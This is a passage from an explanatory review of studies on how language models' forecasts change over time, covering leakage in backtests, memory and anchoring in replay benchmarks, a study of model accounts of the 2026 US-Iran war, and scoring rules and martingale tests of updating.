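Leakage through training is harder to detect. Researchers often look for it by comparing a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff, the date its training data end. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) prove that this comparison can't separate leakage from legitimate knowledge, because a model also has more legitimate knowledge about the months around its cutoff, and that knowledge then becomes outdated. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved after their cutoffs, so no model could have memorised an outcome. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier of these questions, which an auditor would have read as a sign of leakage.

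A faint memory is enough to distort a score. Zhang and Stadie treat leakage as a pull on the honest forecast towards the outcome, with a strength *w* between 0 and 1. The remaining error is (1 − *w*) times the honest error, so the Brier score falls by a share of

1 − (1 − w)² = w(2 − w)

Suppose a model without leaked information would give a rate cut a probability of 0.40, and the bank does cut. If the leak moves the forecast halfway to 1, the model answers 0.70, and its squared error falls by three quarters, from 0.36 to 0.09. The formula assumes that leaked information always moves the forecast toward the correct answer, which won't always be true.

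*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) reports that telling a model to ignore information from after the forecast date doesn't work, because models can't reliably date the information they were trained on. It is better to use questions that resolve after the model's training data end. For their main comparison, Tao and colleagues used only models that came out before the questions opened.

### Changing one thing at a time

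Tao and colleagues describe a forecast with a short formula:

pₜ = f(q, Eₜ, Mₜ₋₁)

Here *q* is the question, *Eₜ* is the evidence that a search service returned at time *t*, *Mₜ₋₁* is the memory the model carries over from the previous time, *f* is the model, and *pₜ* is the probability it gives. In a live test, two systems can differ in evidence, memory and model at once, so researchers can't tell which difference changed the forecast. Frozen evidence lets them change one and hold the others fixed. ForecastGym contains 614 evidence states for 150 questions, with two to seven states per question. Of those questions, 144 had settled in time for scoring.

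In the standard condition, the model reads the current evidence along with its last forecast, its last rationale and a set of notes that it rewrites each time. The researchers hide any item that shows the question's market price, because the model could copy it. They then made these changes:

- **Model.** Four models scored between 0.217 and 0.244 on the last date. Only Claude Sonnet 5, at 0.244, was clearly behind the others.
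- **Search service.** With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the model, four services gave scores between 0.212 and 0.255, a wider spread than the one between models.
- **Evidence.** Without any evidence, the four models scored between 0.258 and 0.300, which is worse than always answering 0.5.

Any two search services returned largely different pages for the same question at the same moment, so anyone who switches services between two updates may see the model's forecast and reasons change even if there has been no news.

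On a question's second date, 71% of the web addresses in the evidence were new, and on every later date more than 40% were. But the size of the model's update had almost no correlation with the number of new addresses (0.02) and only a modest correlation with the size of the market's move (0.26). The number of new pages is therefore a poor measure of how much the evidence has changed, since many of them may repeat the same story.

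### What memory does to steadiness and accuracy

The memory experiment is the most relevant to consistency. Tao and colleagues ran Gemini 3.8 Flash through the same evidence five times, changing only what it could see from earlier dates. The second column below gives the average change in probability from one date to the next, and the third gives how often that change matched the direction of the market's.

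| What the model had from earlier dates | Average change | Same direction as market | Brier, all dates | Brier, last date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last forecast, rationale and notes | 0.045 | 59% | 0.228 | 0.218 |
| Last forecast and rationale | 0.049 | 59% | 0.232 | 0.221 |
| Nothing | 0.084 | 50% | 0.237 | 0.230 |
| All earlier evidence, but no earlier reply | 0.059 | 49% | 0.232 | 0.227 |
| A keyword search of all evidence so far, but no earlier reply | 0.075 | 46% | 0.241 | 0.249 |

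Full memory cut the average change by almost half, from 0.084 to 0.045. Nearly all of the reduction came from the last forecast and rationale, which cut the change to 0.049 without the notes.

The gain in accuracy was much smaller. Averaged over all dates, the Brier score was 0.010 worse without memory (95% interval 0.002 to 0.018). On the last date it was 0.013 worse, but the interval ran from −0.003 to 0.032, so the true difference could be zero. The notes made no significant difference to either score. Their clearest benefit was reducing the input text, since rereading all the earlier evidence took about twice as much for a similar score.

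It is less clear why memory made the forecasts steadier. One reason is that a search on one date misses evidence that earlier searches found. When the model could reread all the earlier evidence, its average change fell to 0.059, even though it never saw its old forecast and so could not copy it. Rereading earlier evidence can therefore produce more than half of the steadying effect.

Another reason is random variation. The model gave only one forecast per evidence state, so the experiment didn't measure how much its forecasts vary when the evidence stays the same. In the repeated-reply experiment in the previous section, stated probabilities had an average standard deviation of about 0.10. Two independent forecasts with that much variation would differ by about 0.11 on average, which is more than the 0.084 that Gemini's forecasts moved without memory. Gemini may vary less than the models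 in that experiment, but much of its movement without memory could be chance.

The same doubt applies to the direction of the changes. Agreement with the market in 59% of cases, rather than 50%, may not reflect better use of evidence. A model that moves only a little from its last forecast is in effect averaging several forecasts, which cancels out some of the random variation, and this alone would make its moves agree with the market's more often. With full memory, the moves were also only about three quarters as large as the market's, a mild under-reaction of the kind that Yuan and colleagues had found.

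Memory can also preserve a mistake. When asked whether Norway's central bank, Norges Bank, would raise its interest rate in September, all four models kept notes that stressed softer inflation. Their probabilities drifted down while the market's rose, and the bank raised its rate. The models' successive rationales would still have seemed coherent to a reader. Tao and colleagues picked this case because it was the largest miss that all the models shared while the market was right, so it doesn't show how often such mistakes happen. Notes don't always keep a model from updating sharply. In another case, on whether an album or film would get a review score above 90, the models raised their probabilities sharply as soon as the first scores appeared.

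The prompt told the models to treat the old forecast as one input among several and not to anchor on it. Without this instruction, memory might have had a stronger effect.

### Forecasts that improve as events unfold

Forecast-Dojo is a larger test of the same kind. Ye and colleagues had 12 models forecast 230 events across 797 event-dates, with four attempts at each. The models could search the stored news, read articles and run calculations. In one condition they started from scratch on every date, and in another they kept a "belief notebook" with their current assessment, evidence and open questions.

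| | First third of the event | Last third of the event |
|---|---|---|
| Research tools, no notebook | 0.670 | 0.606 |
| Research tools and notebook | 0.671 | 0.612 |
| Market prices | 0.597 | 0.438 |

These are mean Brier scores. Models without research tools stayed near 0.769 throughout, even though they knew the date of each forecast. The approaching deadline alone did not improve their forecasts, so the improvement must have come from the news.

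A score of 0.606 looks terrible next to ForecastGym's 0.218, but the two use different scales. Most of the Forecast-Dojo events have several possible outcomes, and its Brier score adds up the squared errors for all of them:

B = Σ (p_c − o_c)²

The sum runs over the outcomes *c*, and *o_c* is 1 for the outcome that happened and 0 for the rest. Suppose five candidates are running for office, and a model gives 0.40 to the eventual winner and 0.15 to each of the others. It scores 0.60² + 4 × 0.15² = 0.45. On the ordinary scale, a forecast of 0.40 on whether that candidate would win scores 0.36. Even on a yes-or-no question, the formula counts the error twice, once for "yes" and once for "no", so a forecast of 0.5 scores 0.50 instead of 0.25.

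Halving the scores wouldn't make them comparable either, because the score for blind guessing depends on the number of outcomes. A forecast that gives *K* outcomes equal probability scores 1 − 1/*K*, which is 0.50 for two outcomes, 0.80 for five and 0.90 for ten. Across the Forecast-Dojo events, guessing scored 0.771 on average, so the models scored about 13% better than guessing in the first third of an event and 21% better in the last third.

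In ForecastGym, by contrast, scores stayed roughly flat as the event approached. The choice of questions could explain the difference. ForecastGym's questions ran for at most two weeks and were mostly about sports and culture, where little useful news may appear before the event. Forecast-Dojo selected events with plenty of relevant news, and dates on which something had happened.

Ye and colleagues also measure new evidence in a better way than counting web pages. For each model, they count the newly dated items that the other models wrote in their notebooks since the last forecast. When this count was in the lowest quarter, the Brier score of models without a notebook improved by 0.007 from one date to the next. When it was in the highest quarter, the score improved by 0.071. The measure misses anything that every model overlooked, but the results suggest that forecasts improve more when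 there is more new evidence.

The notebook improved the Brier score of 6 of the 12 models and worsened it for the other 6. Some of these changes have little to do with judgment. GPT-5.6 Sol improved from 0.554 to 0.546, the best score in the test, but its share of unusable answers, which the researchers score as blind guesses, also fell from 4.5% to 0.5%. On forecasts where both versions gave a usable answer, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.001 worse with the notebook, a negligible difference. As in ForecastGym, the clearest benefit was lower cost. The notebook reduced the cost per forecast by a median of 24% for the five proprietary models, and it saved the most when little had happened since the last date.

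Ye and colleagues don't report how far forecasts moved between dates with and without the notebook, or whether the reasons changed. Their results are good evidence about memory and accuracy, but they don't show that memory makes forecasts steadier.

### Starting from someone else's forecasts

Unlike the two tests above, *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) lets the model decide when to answer. The simulation replays the news from January to March 2026 one day at a time. An agent, meaning a language model that can use tools on its own, starts with 330 open questions and chooses which ones to research and when to revise its forecasts. As questions resolve, it learns the answers and its scores. The Brier skill score in this test runs from 1 for a confident right answer to −1 for a confident wrong one, and an agent that makes no forecast gets 0.

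To compare how well agents adapt, the researchers gave them all the same starting forecasts, taken from the weakest agent, Qwen3.6 Plus. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro improved on these by similar amounts, GLM 5.1 improved less, and Qwen3.6 Plus barely improved. After three months, all of them still scored below 0. They would have done better by withdrawing every forecast, and they had seen their negative scores as the questions resolved. Some of these agents scored above 0 when they started from their own forecasts.

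Goel and colleagues conclude that the agents stayed anchored to their initial predictions. An agent may have revisited a bad forecast and changed it too little, or it may never have revisited it. The second explanation is plausible because there were 330 questions to manage. In early runs, the DeepSeek and Qwen models submitted forecasts on the first day and then only advanced the calendar, until the researchers changed the prompt.

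A second comparison has the same ambiguity. The answer GPT-5.5 rated most likely was right for 24.8% of questions when it revised its forecasts during the simulation, and for 31.2% when the researchers asked about each question separately, one day before it resolved, without showing the earlier forecast. The higher accuracy could come from having no earlier forecast to anchor on, or from handling one question at a time. Including the old forecast in half of the separate sessions would show how much of the gap comes from anchoring.

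Goel and colleagues also tested memory by stopping agents from writing notes, and all three models they tried did worse. These notes could hold lessons from resolved questions that help with other questions, whereas the notes in ForecastGym and Forecast-Dojo cover one question each. The result is therefore not directly comparable with the other two tests, although it looks like stronger support for memory. The simulation also keeps a file with the agent's latest forecast for every question. If agents still had that file when they couldn't write notes, the experiment measured the effect of notes but not the effect of seeing an old forecast.

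When Goel and colleagues read the agents' reasoning, they found that memory both helped and hurt. Agents with notes often kept a sensible forecast when a search returned weak or stale evidence, while those without notes reasoned from scratch and changed their forecasts too much. But agents also treated their earlier rationales as established facts, which made them overconfident. The researchers don't count how often either happened.

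### Is the model agreeing with itself or copying?

Suppose the central-bank model gives a probability of 0.55 on date 2, citing a weak job market, and gives the same probability and reason on date 3. If the date 3 prompt included the date 2 reply, the model may have weighed the evidence again and reached the same conclusion, or it may have copied. If the prompt didn't include that reply, the model can't have copied it, but it also had no earlier answer to keep or revise. The second answer is a new sample from the same model, and any difference between the two replies may be due to chance.

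Some systems carry forward their own account of a question as evidence accumulates. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026), for example, describes a forecasting agent that can see its current probability and summary of the evidence as it searches. Steady summaries from any such system don't show that the model would reach the same view again from the evidence alone.

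*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) measured how seeing an earlier answer affects a model's final one. Models chose between two latitudes for a city, then gave a final answer after receiving advice from another, fictitious model. The first answer either stayed visible or was replaced with "xx". Averaged over all kinds of advice, Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when it could see the first one and in 32.5% when it couldn't. It never changed its answer when the first one was visible and the advice was blank. With the answer hidden and the advice blank, any change must come from random variation or small differences in the prompt, so this condition provides a baseline for the others. The questions were simple and the models received no real evidence, but a replay could use the same comparison.

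Each design answers a different question:

| What the model sees | What the test can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Current evidence only | Whether fresh forecasts follow the evidence | Whether the model revises an earlier view sensibly |
| All evidence so far, no earlier reply | Whether a fuller record makes forecasts steadier | Whether the model would stand by its earlier reasons |
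| Its last forecast and rationale | How steady it looks to a user in a continuing conversation | Whether it agrees with the old reasons or copies them |
| Its own notes | Whether memory saves work or preserves mistakes | Which part of the notes has the effect |
| Another model's forecasts | How far it moves from a bad starting point | Whether it treats its own forecasts the same way |

Researchers can learn more by combining these designs on a date without news. An analyst could ask the central-bank model for its date 3 reply twenty times with the date 2 reply hidden and twenty times with it visible, which would show how much seeing the old reply reduces random variation. In a third set, the analyst could replace the date 2 reply with an invented one that gives 0.20 and cites a strong job market. The evidence still contains the weak jobs report, so a model that weighs the evidence should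 reject the invented reply. If the model answers about 0.20 and repeats that the job market is strong, it is copying the invented reply. Kumaran and colleagues made a similar substitution in one task, where they showed a model a wrong answer in place of its own.

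## How did models' accounts of one war change over eleven points in time?

Replays mostly score a model's probabilities and give less attention to its reasons. In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou concentrated on models' reasoning about the war that began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. They gave five models the news as it stood at eleven points between 27 February and 6 March, and asked what would happen next. The models were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Qwen3.5-35B and Kimi K2.5.

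### What the models saw

Each point marks an event, such as an attack on an oil tanker or Qatar's decision to halt gas production. Several events fell on the same day, so the eleven points cover six dates. The researchers wrote 42 checkable questions, three to five for each point. They also asked five open questions at every point: what the US and Israel might do, what Iran might do, how other major countries might react, whether the conflict would become a global war, and how and when it would end.

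The researchers scored the models' accuracy on checkable questions, but they repeated only questions whose answers could not be marked right or wrong. No question therefore has both an accuracy score and a record of how the answers changed.

The researchers asked every question in a new conversation, where the model had no memory of its earlier replies, so the study can't show a model revising a view it had held. They asked each question only once at each point in time. They used a setting that makes word choice less random, but they didn't measure how much the answers still varied.

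The prompt contained articles from before the event, newest first. The collection grew from 158 articles to 1,787, but the researchers capped the prompt at 480,000 characters and dropped the oldest articles when it was full. The first prompt had about 244,000 characters, or roughly 1,500 per article, so the cap leaves room for about 310 articles of that length, a sixth of the final collection. By 6 March the prompt probably no longer contained any news from before the war. If a model stopped mentioning the pre-war talks, the reason may be that the articles about them had been dropped, rather than that its assessment had changed.

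### Strikes and diplomacy on the same day

One conflict appeared before the war began. On 27 February the researchers asked whether the US was likely to strike Iran, and separately whether it could prioritize sanctions or diplomatic pressure over military action. The paper publishes scores for these questions, from which a reader can work out the probabilities, because the strikes began the next day:

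| Model | US strikes on Iran | Sanctions or diplomacy first | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 1.26 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.85 | 0.41 | 1.26 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 1.35 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.75 | 0.65 | 1.40 |

Li, Li and Zhou report that GPT-5.4 and Gemini gave a lot of weight to reports of progress at talks in Geneva, while Claude argued that the military buildup had created its own momentum. They consider Claude's position more consistent. But all five models, including Claude, gave the two outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 1, which is inconsistent if the outcomes exclude each other.

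The outcomes may not exclude each other. Neither question has a deadline, so the US could have put diplomacy first for a month and then attacked. The second question is also only about what the US "could" do. A forecaster could defend 0.75 and 0.60 on a loose reading, so this is only weak evidence of incoherence. A fixed date would have made the outcomes mutually exclusive, for example strikes or no strikes before 15 March.

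The answers to the open questions showed a similar tension. Before the strikes, GPT-5.4 described a narrow nuclear deal mediated by Oman as the most likely way out, and treated the continuing talks as a sign that Washington had not finally decided on immediate war. Yet it had put the chance of strikes at 0.75 in answer to another question. Each question began a new conversation, so the model never had both answers in its context.

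### From "global war" to "globalized regional war"

Li, Li and Zhou divide the eleven points into three phases: 27–28 February, 1–3 March, and a single point on 6 March. No model predicted a world war, in the sense of direct fighting between major nuclear powers, in any phase, so a record of the answers alone would show no change.

The models' reasons changed a good deal. In the first phase, they used "global war" in a strict military sense. GPT-5.4 wrote that such a war would imply "broad entry of multiple major powers", and considered Russia and China unlikely to fight for Iran. Between 1 and 3 March, the war spread to oil tankers and gas plants, and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz nearly stopped. The models then wrote more about damage to the world economy. Gemini still considered a traditional world war unlikely, but called a "Globalized Regional War" highly likely because the fighting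 was already affecting supply chains, energy markets and diplomacy.

On 6 March the emphasis moved again, to accidents and the collapse of the Iranian state. Qwen's account included the risks posed by Iran's "Mosaic" doctrine, which lets local commanders act on their own, and by a stray missile hitting a NATO base or a Chinese tanker. Kimi's included a possible civil war that would draw in Turkey, Pakistan and Russia.

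Gemini's reply, at least, doesn't show drift in the meaning of a term. It keeps the old meaning, answers "unlikely" under that meaning, and introduces a second term for something the new evidence supports. It would have been drift if a model had first defined a global war as one between great powers and then raised its probability because oil was expensive. This mistake is easy to make because the question doesn't define "global war" and leaves the definition to each reply.

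Checking whether a model made the mistake requires its definition and its probability at every point. The prompt also asked for a probability after the open questions, but Li, Li and Zhou extracted probabilities only for the 42 checkable questions. They released the full replies, so other researchers could extract the rest.

The quotations in the paper can't settle it either. For this question, they come from GPT-5.4 in the first phase, Gemini and Claude in the second, and Qwen and Kimi in the third, so a reader can't see whether any one model changed its terms between phases. Li, Li and Zhou read every reply and report that the models shifted together. That is better evidence than a few quotations, but it rests on their own summaries. They also set the boundaries between phases by hand, partly according to events and changes in the news, so the phases would match the events to some extent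 regardless. They didn't calculate a statistic for how far an account had moved from one point to the next, which automatic measures of written reasons can provide.

The agreement among the models is also weaker evidence than it seems. All five received the same articles, which included analysis as well as reporting. If commentators had begun to describe the war as a global economic crisis by 2 March, the models may have repeated their view. A simple test would be to count how often the articles used this framing at each point.

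### How and when would the war end?

The second narrative is easier to compare with events. Before the strikes, all the models predicted a fairly quick diplomatic settlement. Once the war began, they predicted that the US and Israel would use military pressure to force Iran into an agreement. By early March they had largely stopped predicting a comprehensive settlement and instead predicted that economic pain would exhaust both sides. On 6 March they predicted an indirect and untidy ceasefire, forced by the cost of the war and a shortage of US interceptor missiles.

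The researchers summarised the timelines by hand:

| Model | 27–28 February | 1–3 March | 6 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | De-escalation in 1–4 weeks, interim framework in 1–3 months | Informal pause in 1–3 weeks, fragile stability in 1–3 months | First real de-escalation in 2–4 weeks, then a frozen conflict |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Ceasefire framework in 2–8 weeks | Pause from exhaustion in 3–8 weeks, preliminary talks in 3–6 months | Formal framework in 6–12 weeks |
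| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Decisive period of 2–4 weeks, transfer of power in 1–3 months | End of intense combat in 4–8 weeks | Intense pressure for 4–8 weeks, end of hostilities in 3–6 months |
| Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5 | De-escalation and political transition in 2–6 weeks | Tactical pause and negotiated de-escalation in 4–8 weeks | De-escalation in 4–8 weeks, then a frozen conflict |

Most of the ranges get longer, but the events in the cells change too. Claude's first range ends in a ceasefire framework, its second in a pause and its third in a formal framework. The longer ranges could mean that Claude's forecast became more pessimistic, or that Claude was describing a later stage of the same process.

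The US and Iran agreed to a two-week ceasefire on 8 April, 33 days after the last point in the study. That date is within the 4–8 weeks that Qwen and Kimi gave for de-escalation on 6 March, and is five days after the end of GPT-5.4's range. But Claude's first range of 2–8 weeks also includes 8 April, as does Qwen and Kimi's first range of 2–6 weeks. Another week of news therefore didn't clearly improve the forecasts of when the fighting would first pause, except perhaps Gemini's.

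Claude's forecast was less accurate for the later stages. Talks in Pakistan failed in April, and President Trump extended the ceasefire with no end date, according to ABC News' *Trump says negotiating period with Iran 'could take longer' than 60 days* (2026). An interim deal took effect on 18 June, when the US lifted its blockade of Iran, according to The Straits Times' *US-Iran deal takes effect, questions remain* (2026). If the deal counts as the "formal framework" Claude predicted, it came after about 15 weeks instead of 6 to 12.

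The ceasefire and MOU also didn't last. The two countries were striking each other again by early July, according to ABC News' *How the US-Iran ceasefire and MOU broke down* (2026), and the US restored its blockade on 15 July, according to Arab News' *US reimposes its blockade on Iran after Tehran’s attacks on ships* (2026). Hostilities did not end within the 3–6 months Gemini had predicted.

ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reported that in late November the talks were stalled and strikes continued, though with less intensity than at the start of the war. On 4 December, CBS News' *Live Updates* reported more attacks on tankers and an Iranian official's statement that the country's seven conditions for reopening the Strait of Hormuz were not negotiable. This may count as the "frozen conflict" that GPT-5.4, Qwen and Kimi expected, depending on how much fighting a frozen conflict can include.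 The models' broader expectation on 6 March, that a pause would come within weeks but a lasting settlement would take months or years, has been right so far.

This is only one war, and a forecast range of 4–8 weeks is wide enough to be right by luck. A correct date also doesn't confirm the reasoning behind the forecast, because a shortage of interceptors, Pakistan's mediation or domestic politics could each have led to a ceasefire in that range.

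### A score that rewards overconfidence

For the 42 checkable questions, Li, Li and Zhou used one minus the mean absolute error:

Score = 1 − (1/N) × Σ |pᵢ − oᵢ|

The symbols mean the same as in the Brier score, but a higher score is better. A perfect forecaster scores 1, and one who always answers 0.5 scores 0.50.

| Theme | Questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Outbreak and military spillover | 13 | 0.74 |
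| Escalation and involvement of other countries | 13 | 0.67 |
| Economic effects | 9 | 0.79 |
| Political signalling and the Iranian leadership | 7 | 0.67 |
| All questions | 42 | 0.72 |

Li, Li and Zhou conclude that the models were more reliable at tracing economic consequences than at judging political intentions. That may be true, but the economic questions may also have been easier. Four of the nine came after Qatar had stopped producing liquefied gas, and asked whether shortages would follow, prices would rise, other energy facilities could become targets and importers would look for other suppliers. The scores imply that all four things happened and that every model answered above 0.5 for each. The average score at this point was 0.85, the highest of the eleven, but answering 1.0 to all four questions would have scored 1.00.

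The formula has a deeper problem, because it rewards forecasters for exaggerating. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening and a forecaster reports the probability p. The forecaster scores p if the event happens and 1 − p if it doesn't, so the expected score is:

0.7 × p + 0.3 × (1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p

This rises all the way to p = 1. The Brier score behaves differently:

| Reported probability | Expected score in the war study (higher is better) | Expected Brier score (lower is better) |
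|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

Under the Brier score, the honest answer of 0.7 is best. Statisticians call a score proper when honest answers do best on average. Under the mean absolute error, the best strategy is to report 1 whenever the chance is above one half and 0 whenever it is below. Li, Li and Zhou acknowledge that assertive estimates can inflate a model's score when they turn out to be right, but exaggeration improves the score on average even after counting the times it is wrong.

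Mean absolute error has a serious defect as a measure of updating, because it can reward a model for ignoring the difference between weak and strong evidence. A model that moved from 0.55 to 0.70 on good but inconclusive evidence would have a higher expected error than one that answered 1.0 both times.

It also makes the ranking of the models hard to interpret. GPT-5.4 came last with 0.63, while the other four scored between 0.73 and 0.75, but GPT-5.4 also tended to be cautious. It gave Iranian retaliation a probability of 0.80, compared with Claude's 0.95, and averaged 0.73 on the four gas questions, compared with Qwen's 0.91, although both models favored the correct outcome each time. The paper lists a score for every question and model, and the squared error is (1 − score)², so readers can recalculate the ranking with the Brier score.

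Some of the outcomes are also debatable. The researchers counted an event as not having happened if it hadn't happened by the time they wrote the paper, allowing at least a week for each question. That cutoff might affect the answer to one question, which asked whether American naval forces could escort commercial shipping. CBS News reported that by December the US said it had guided more than 4,000 vessels out of the Persian Gulf.

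The question of whether Iran would withdraw from its nuclear non-proliferation commitments had the lowest average, 0.18. Claude wrote that a formal withdrawal from the treaty was unlikely, yet its score implies a probability of 0.66. Claude may have contradicted itself, or counted breaches of lesser commitments as a withdrawal.

### A successor named too soon

The study depends on the models seeing only news from before each event, but one of its examples casts doubt on whether they did. The paper prints all five models' replies to a question about whether Iran would retaliate for the strikes of 28 February. Four models treat the strikes as something that might still happen. Claude mentions that an Israeli strike has killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, that his son Mojtaba has succeeded him, and that Iran has already hit US bases in five countries.

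Li, Li and Zhou date the son's appointment to 3 March, but Iranian state television announced it on Sunday 8 March, according to OPB's *Mojtaba Khamenei, son of Iran's supreme leader, has been named his successor* (2026). The Jakarta Post (2026) puts the official statement just after midnight in Tehran, which explains why Fortune (2026) gives the day as Monday. The 3 March date is also too late for a reply based on news from before the strikes. The researchers may have relied on an earlier, unconfirmed report, but they appear to have misdated this time point by several days.

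Misdating can't explain Claude's reply, however, because it also quotes Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, as saying that when attacked "we have no choice but to respond". He said this in a video on 8 March, according to Business Today's *'Tehran will not bow'* (2026). That is eight days after the strikes, two days after the study's last point and one day after its news collection is supposed to end. The reply also mentions Israel's threat to target whoever was chosen, which The Jakarta Post reported in its story on the appointment. Moving one of the eleven points by a few days would not put all of this into a prompt for 28 February, so this is leakage.

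The leaked text most likely came from a news page that its publisher kept updating. The researchers filtered articles by publication date, but downloaded the text of many of them separately. A page first published in late February and rewritten in March would pass the filter with its new text. El Lahib and colleagues found this failure, among others, in date-filtered searches. Claude's reply supports this explanation, because it describes its articles as running from late January to late February and cites Fox News, one of the study's sources, for the attacks on US bases. Training data are a less likely source, because they ended before the war began. All five models were supposed to receive the same articles, so the other four probably had the leaked text too and didn't use it.

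A second reply from Claude dated 28 February also names Mojtaba Khamenei. Li, Li and Zhou quote it as an example of good reasoning about the pressures on an untested leader. The reasoning may be good, but the reply identifies the leader more than a week before Iran announced who he was.

Claude's accounts, read in date order, contradict the course of events. In the 28 February account, Iran has a new supreme leader who needs to prove himself, but on 6 March Claude describes a "leadership vacuum" in which nobody has clear authority to negotiate. The second account fits what was publicly known at the time. The cap on the prompt could explain the reversal, since by 6 March a page dated February would have been among the thousand or more articles that no longer fit. Comparing Claude's claims across dates would have revealed the problem, even to someone who didn't know how the war turned out.

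The leak probably helped Claude on at least one question. Claude gave retaliation a probability of 0.95, the highest of the five models, and listed the attacks on US bases among its reasons. Its overall score of 0.73 was no better than most of the others, so there is no sign of a large advantage across the study. Searching the released replies for names and events from after each point would show how many other answers the leak affected.

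## Do models' probabilities move as evidence warrants?

The war study gives only one probability per model for each question. A series of probabilities for the same question allows stricter tests, and some of these work even if nobody knows how the question turned out or how strong each piece of news was. Economists have used such tests to study people's beliefs. The tests rely on the fact that forecasters who already use everything they know can't predict the direction of their next change of mind.

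### Why the next change should be unpredictable

Suppose the central-bank model gives a rate cut a probability of 0.40 on the day before a jobs report, and the report is equally likely to be weak or strong. If 0.40 is right, the bank cuts rates in 80 out of 200 such months. The report is weak in 100 of the 200 months, and if the right probability after a weak report is 0.55, the bank cuts in 55 of those. The other 25 cuts come in the 100 months with a strong report, so the right probability after a strong report is 0.25. The average of 0.55 and 0.25 is 0.40, the same as the model's probability before the report.

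The same counting works for any number of possible reports. If pₜ is the forecast now and pₜ₊₁ is the next one, then

E[pₜ₊₁ | everything known at time t] = pₜ

Here E is the average over everything that could happen next, weighted by probability. This condition is called the martingale property. If tomorrow's forecast would be higher than today's on average, today's forecast is too low.

The martingale property allows a forecaster to make large changes and to become more confident. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) tracks the probabilities that a forecasting agent, DeepForecaster-PPO, recorded while it researched each question. Between the first and last records, the agent's forecasts became more confident and its Brier score improved on all three sets of questions, for example from 0.200 to 0.160 on 229 questions from ForecastBench. Useful evidence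 should have these effects. The agent would violate the martingale property only if one could predict from its earlier forecasts which way the later ones would move.

The counting also depended on 0.40 being the right starting probability. If the bank cuts in 120 of 200 such months, a model that starts at 0.40 will drift upward on average even if it updates correctly on every report. A failed test therefore shows that either the starting probabilities or the updates are wrong, but it can't show which.

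### How much movement is too much?

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, use the martingale property to test whether a forecaster's probabilities move by the right amount. They define movement as the sum of the squared changes in a forecast, and the uncertainty of a forecast p as p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and zero when p is 0 or 1. For a forecaster who updates correctly, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty.

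The proof takes one line of algebra. For a change from p to q, movement minus the reduction in uncertainty is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

The value of 2p − 1 is already fixed when the news arrives, and p − q averages zero by the martingale property, so both sides of the equation average zero. Adding up the steps gives the same result for a whole series.

In the jobs example, the forecast moves by 0.15 either way, so movement is 0.15² = 0.0225. Uncertainty starts at 0.24, then rises to 0.2475 after a weak report or falls to 0.1875 after a strong one. The average of those two values is 0.2175, which is 0.0225 lower than at the start.

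Once a question resolves, the forecast is 0 or 1 and no uncertainty is left, so the expected movement from the first forecast, p, to resolution is p(1 − p). Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with someone who watches two coin tosses and forecasts whether both will be heads, starting at 0.25. If the first coin lands heads, the forecast rises to 0.50 and then goes to 0 or 1, for a total movement of 0.3125. If the first coin lands tails, the forecast drops to 0 and stays there, for a total of 0.0625. The average is 0.1875, or 0.25 × 0.75.

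Now take two forecasts that start at 0.5 and end at 1:

| Path | Squared changes | Movement | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.7, 0.5, 0.7, 1 | 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| 0.5, 0.8, 0.4, 0.8, 1 | 0.09 + 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.25 |

Neither path is evidence of bad updating, although the second looks erratic. News on one question can point both ways for months while another question has hardly any news, and the two sides of the equation have to match only on average over many questions. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a single path starting at 0.5 can count against a forecaster at the 95% level if its movement exceeds about 2.07, and their simulations suggest that the true limit is nearer 1.3. A single path can't count against a forecaster for moving too little. For example, a politician who will win unless he makes a gaffe becomes slightly more likely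 to win on each quiet day, so a correct forecast can rise to 1 in small steps with almost no squared movement.

For ordinary use, they recommend comparing averages, and only when the movements in the data add up to at least 3. That takes about a dozen resolved questions if the probabilities start at 0.5, and more if they start elsewhere. They applied the test to forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events, made by more than 3,000 people between 2011 and 2014, and found 20% more movement than reduction in uncertainty. In their simple models, overreacting to news or neglecting earlier evidence produces too much movement, while underreacting or favoring an existing belief produces too little.

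Random variation also adds movement. If each stated probability contains independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.10, about the average for repeated replies in the experiment described earlier, every update adds 2 × 0.10² = 0.02 to the expected movement. Ten updates add 0.20, almost as much as the 0.25 expected on a question that starts at 0.5. A model could therefore fail the test just because its answers vary randomly. It could also pass despite a serious fault, because 2p − 1 is zero at 0.5. For example, a model that went from 0.5 to 0.75 on every question, regardless of the evidence, would show no excess movement.

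### The Martingale Score

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, look for a particular violation of the martingale property. They call it entrenchment, a tendency to update further toward whatever one already believed. They fit a straight line through many pairs of prior beliefs and changes:

change = M × prior + constant + error

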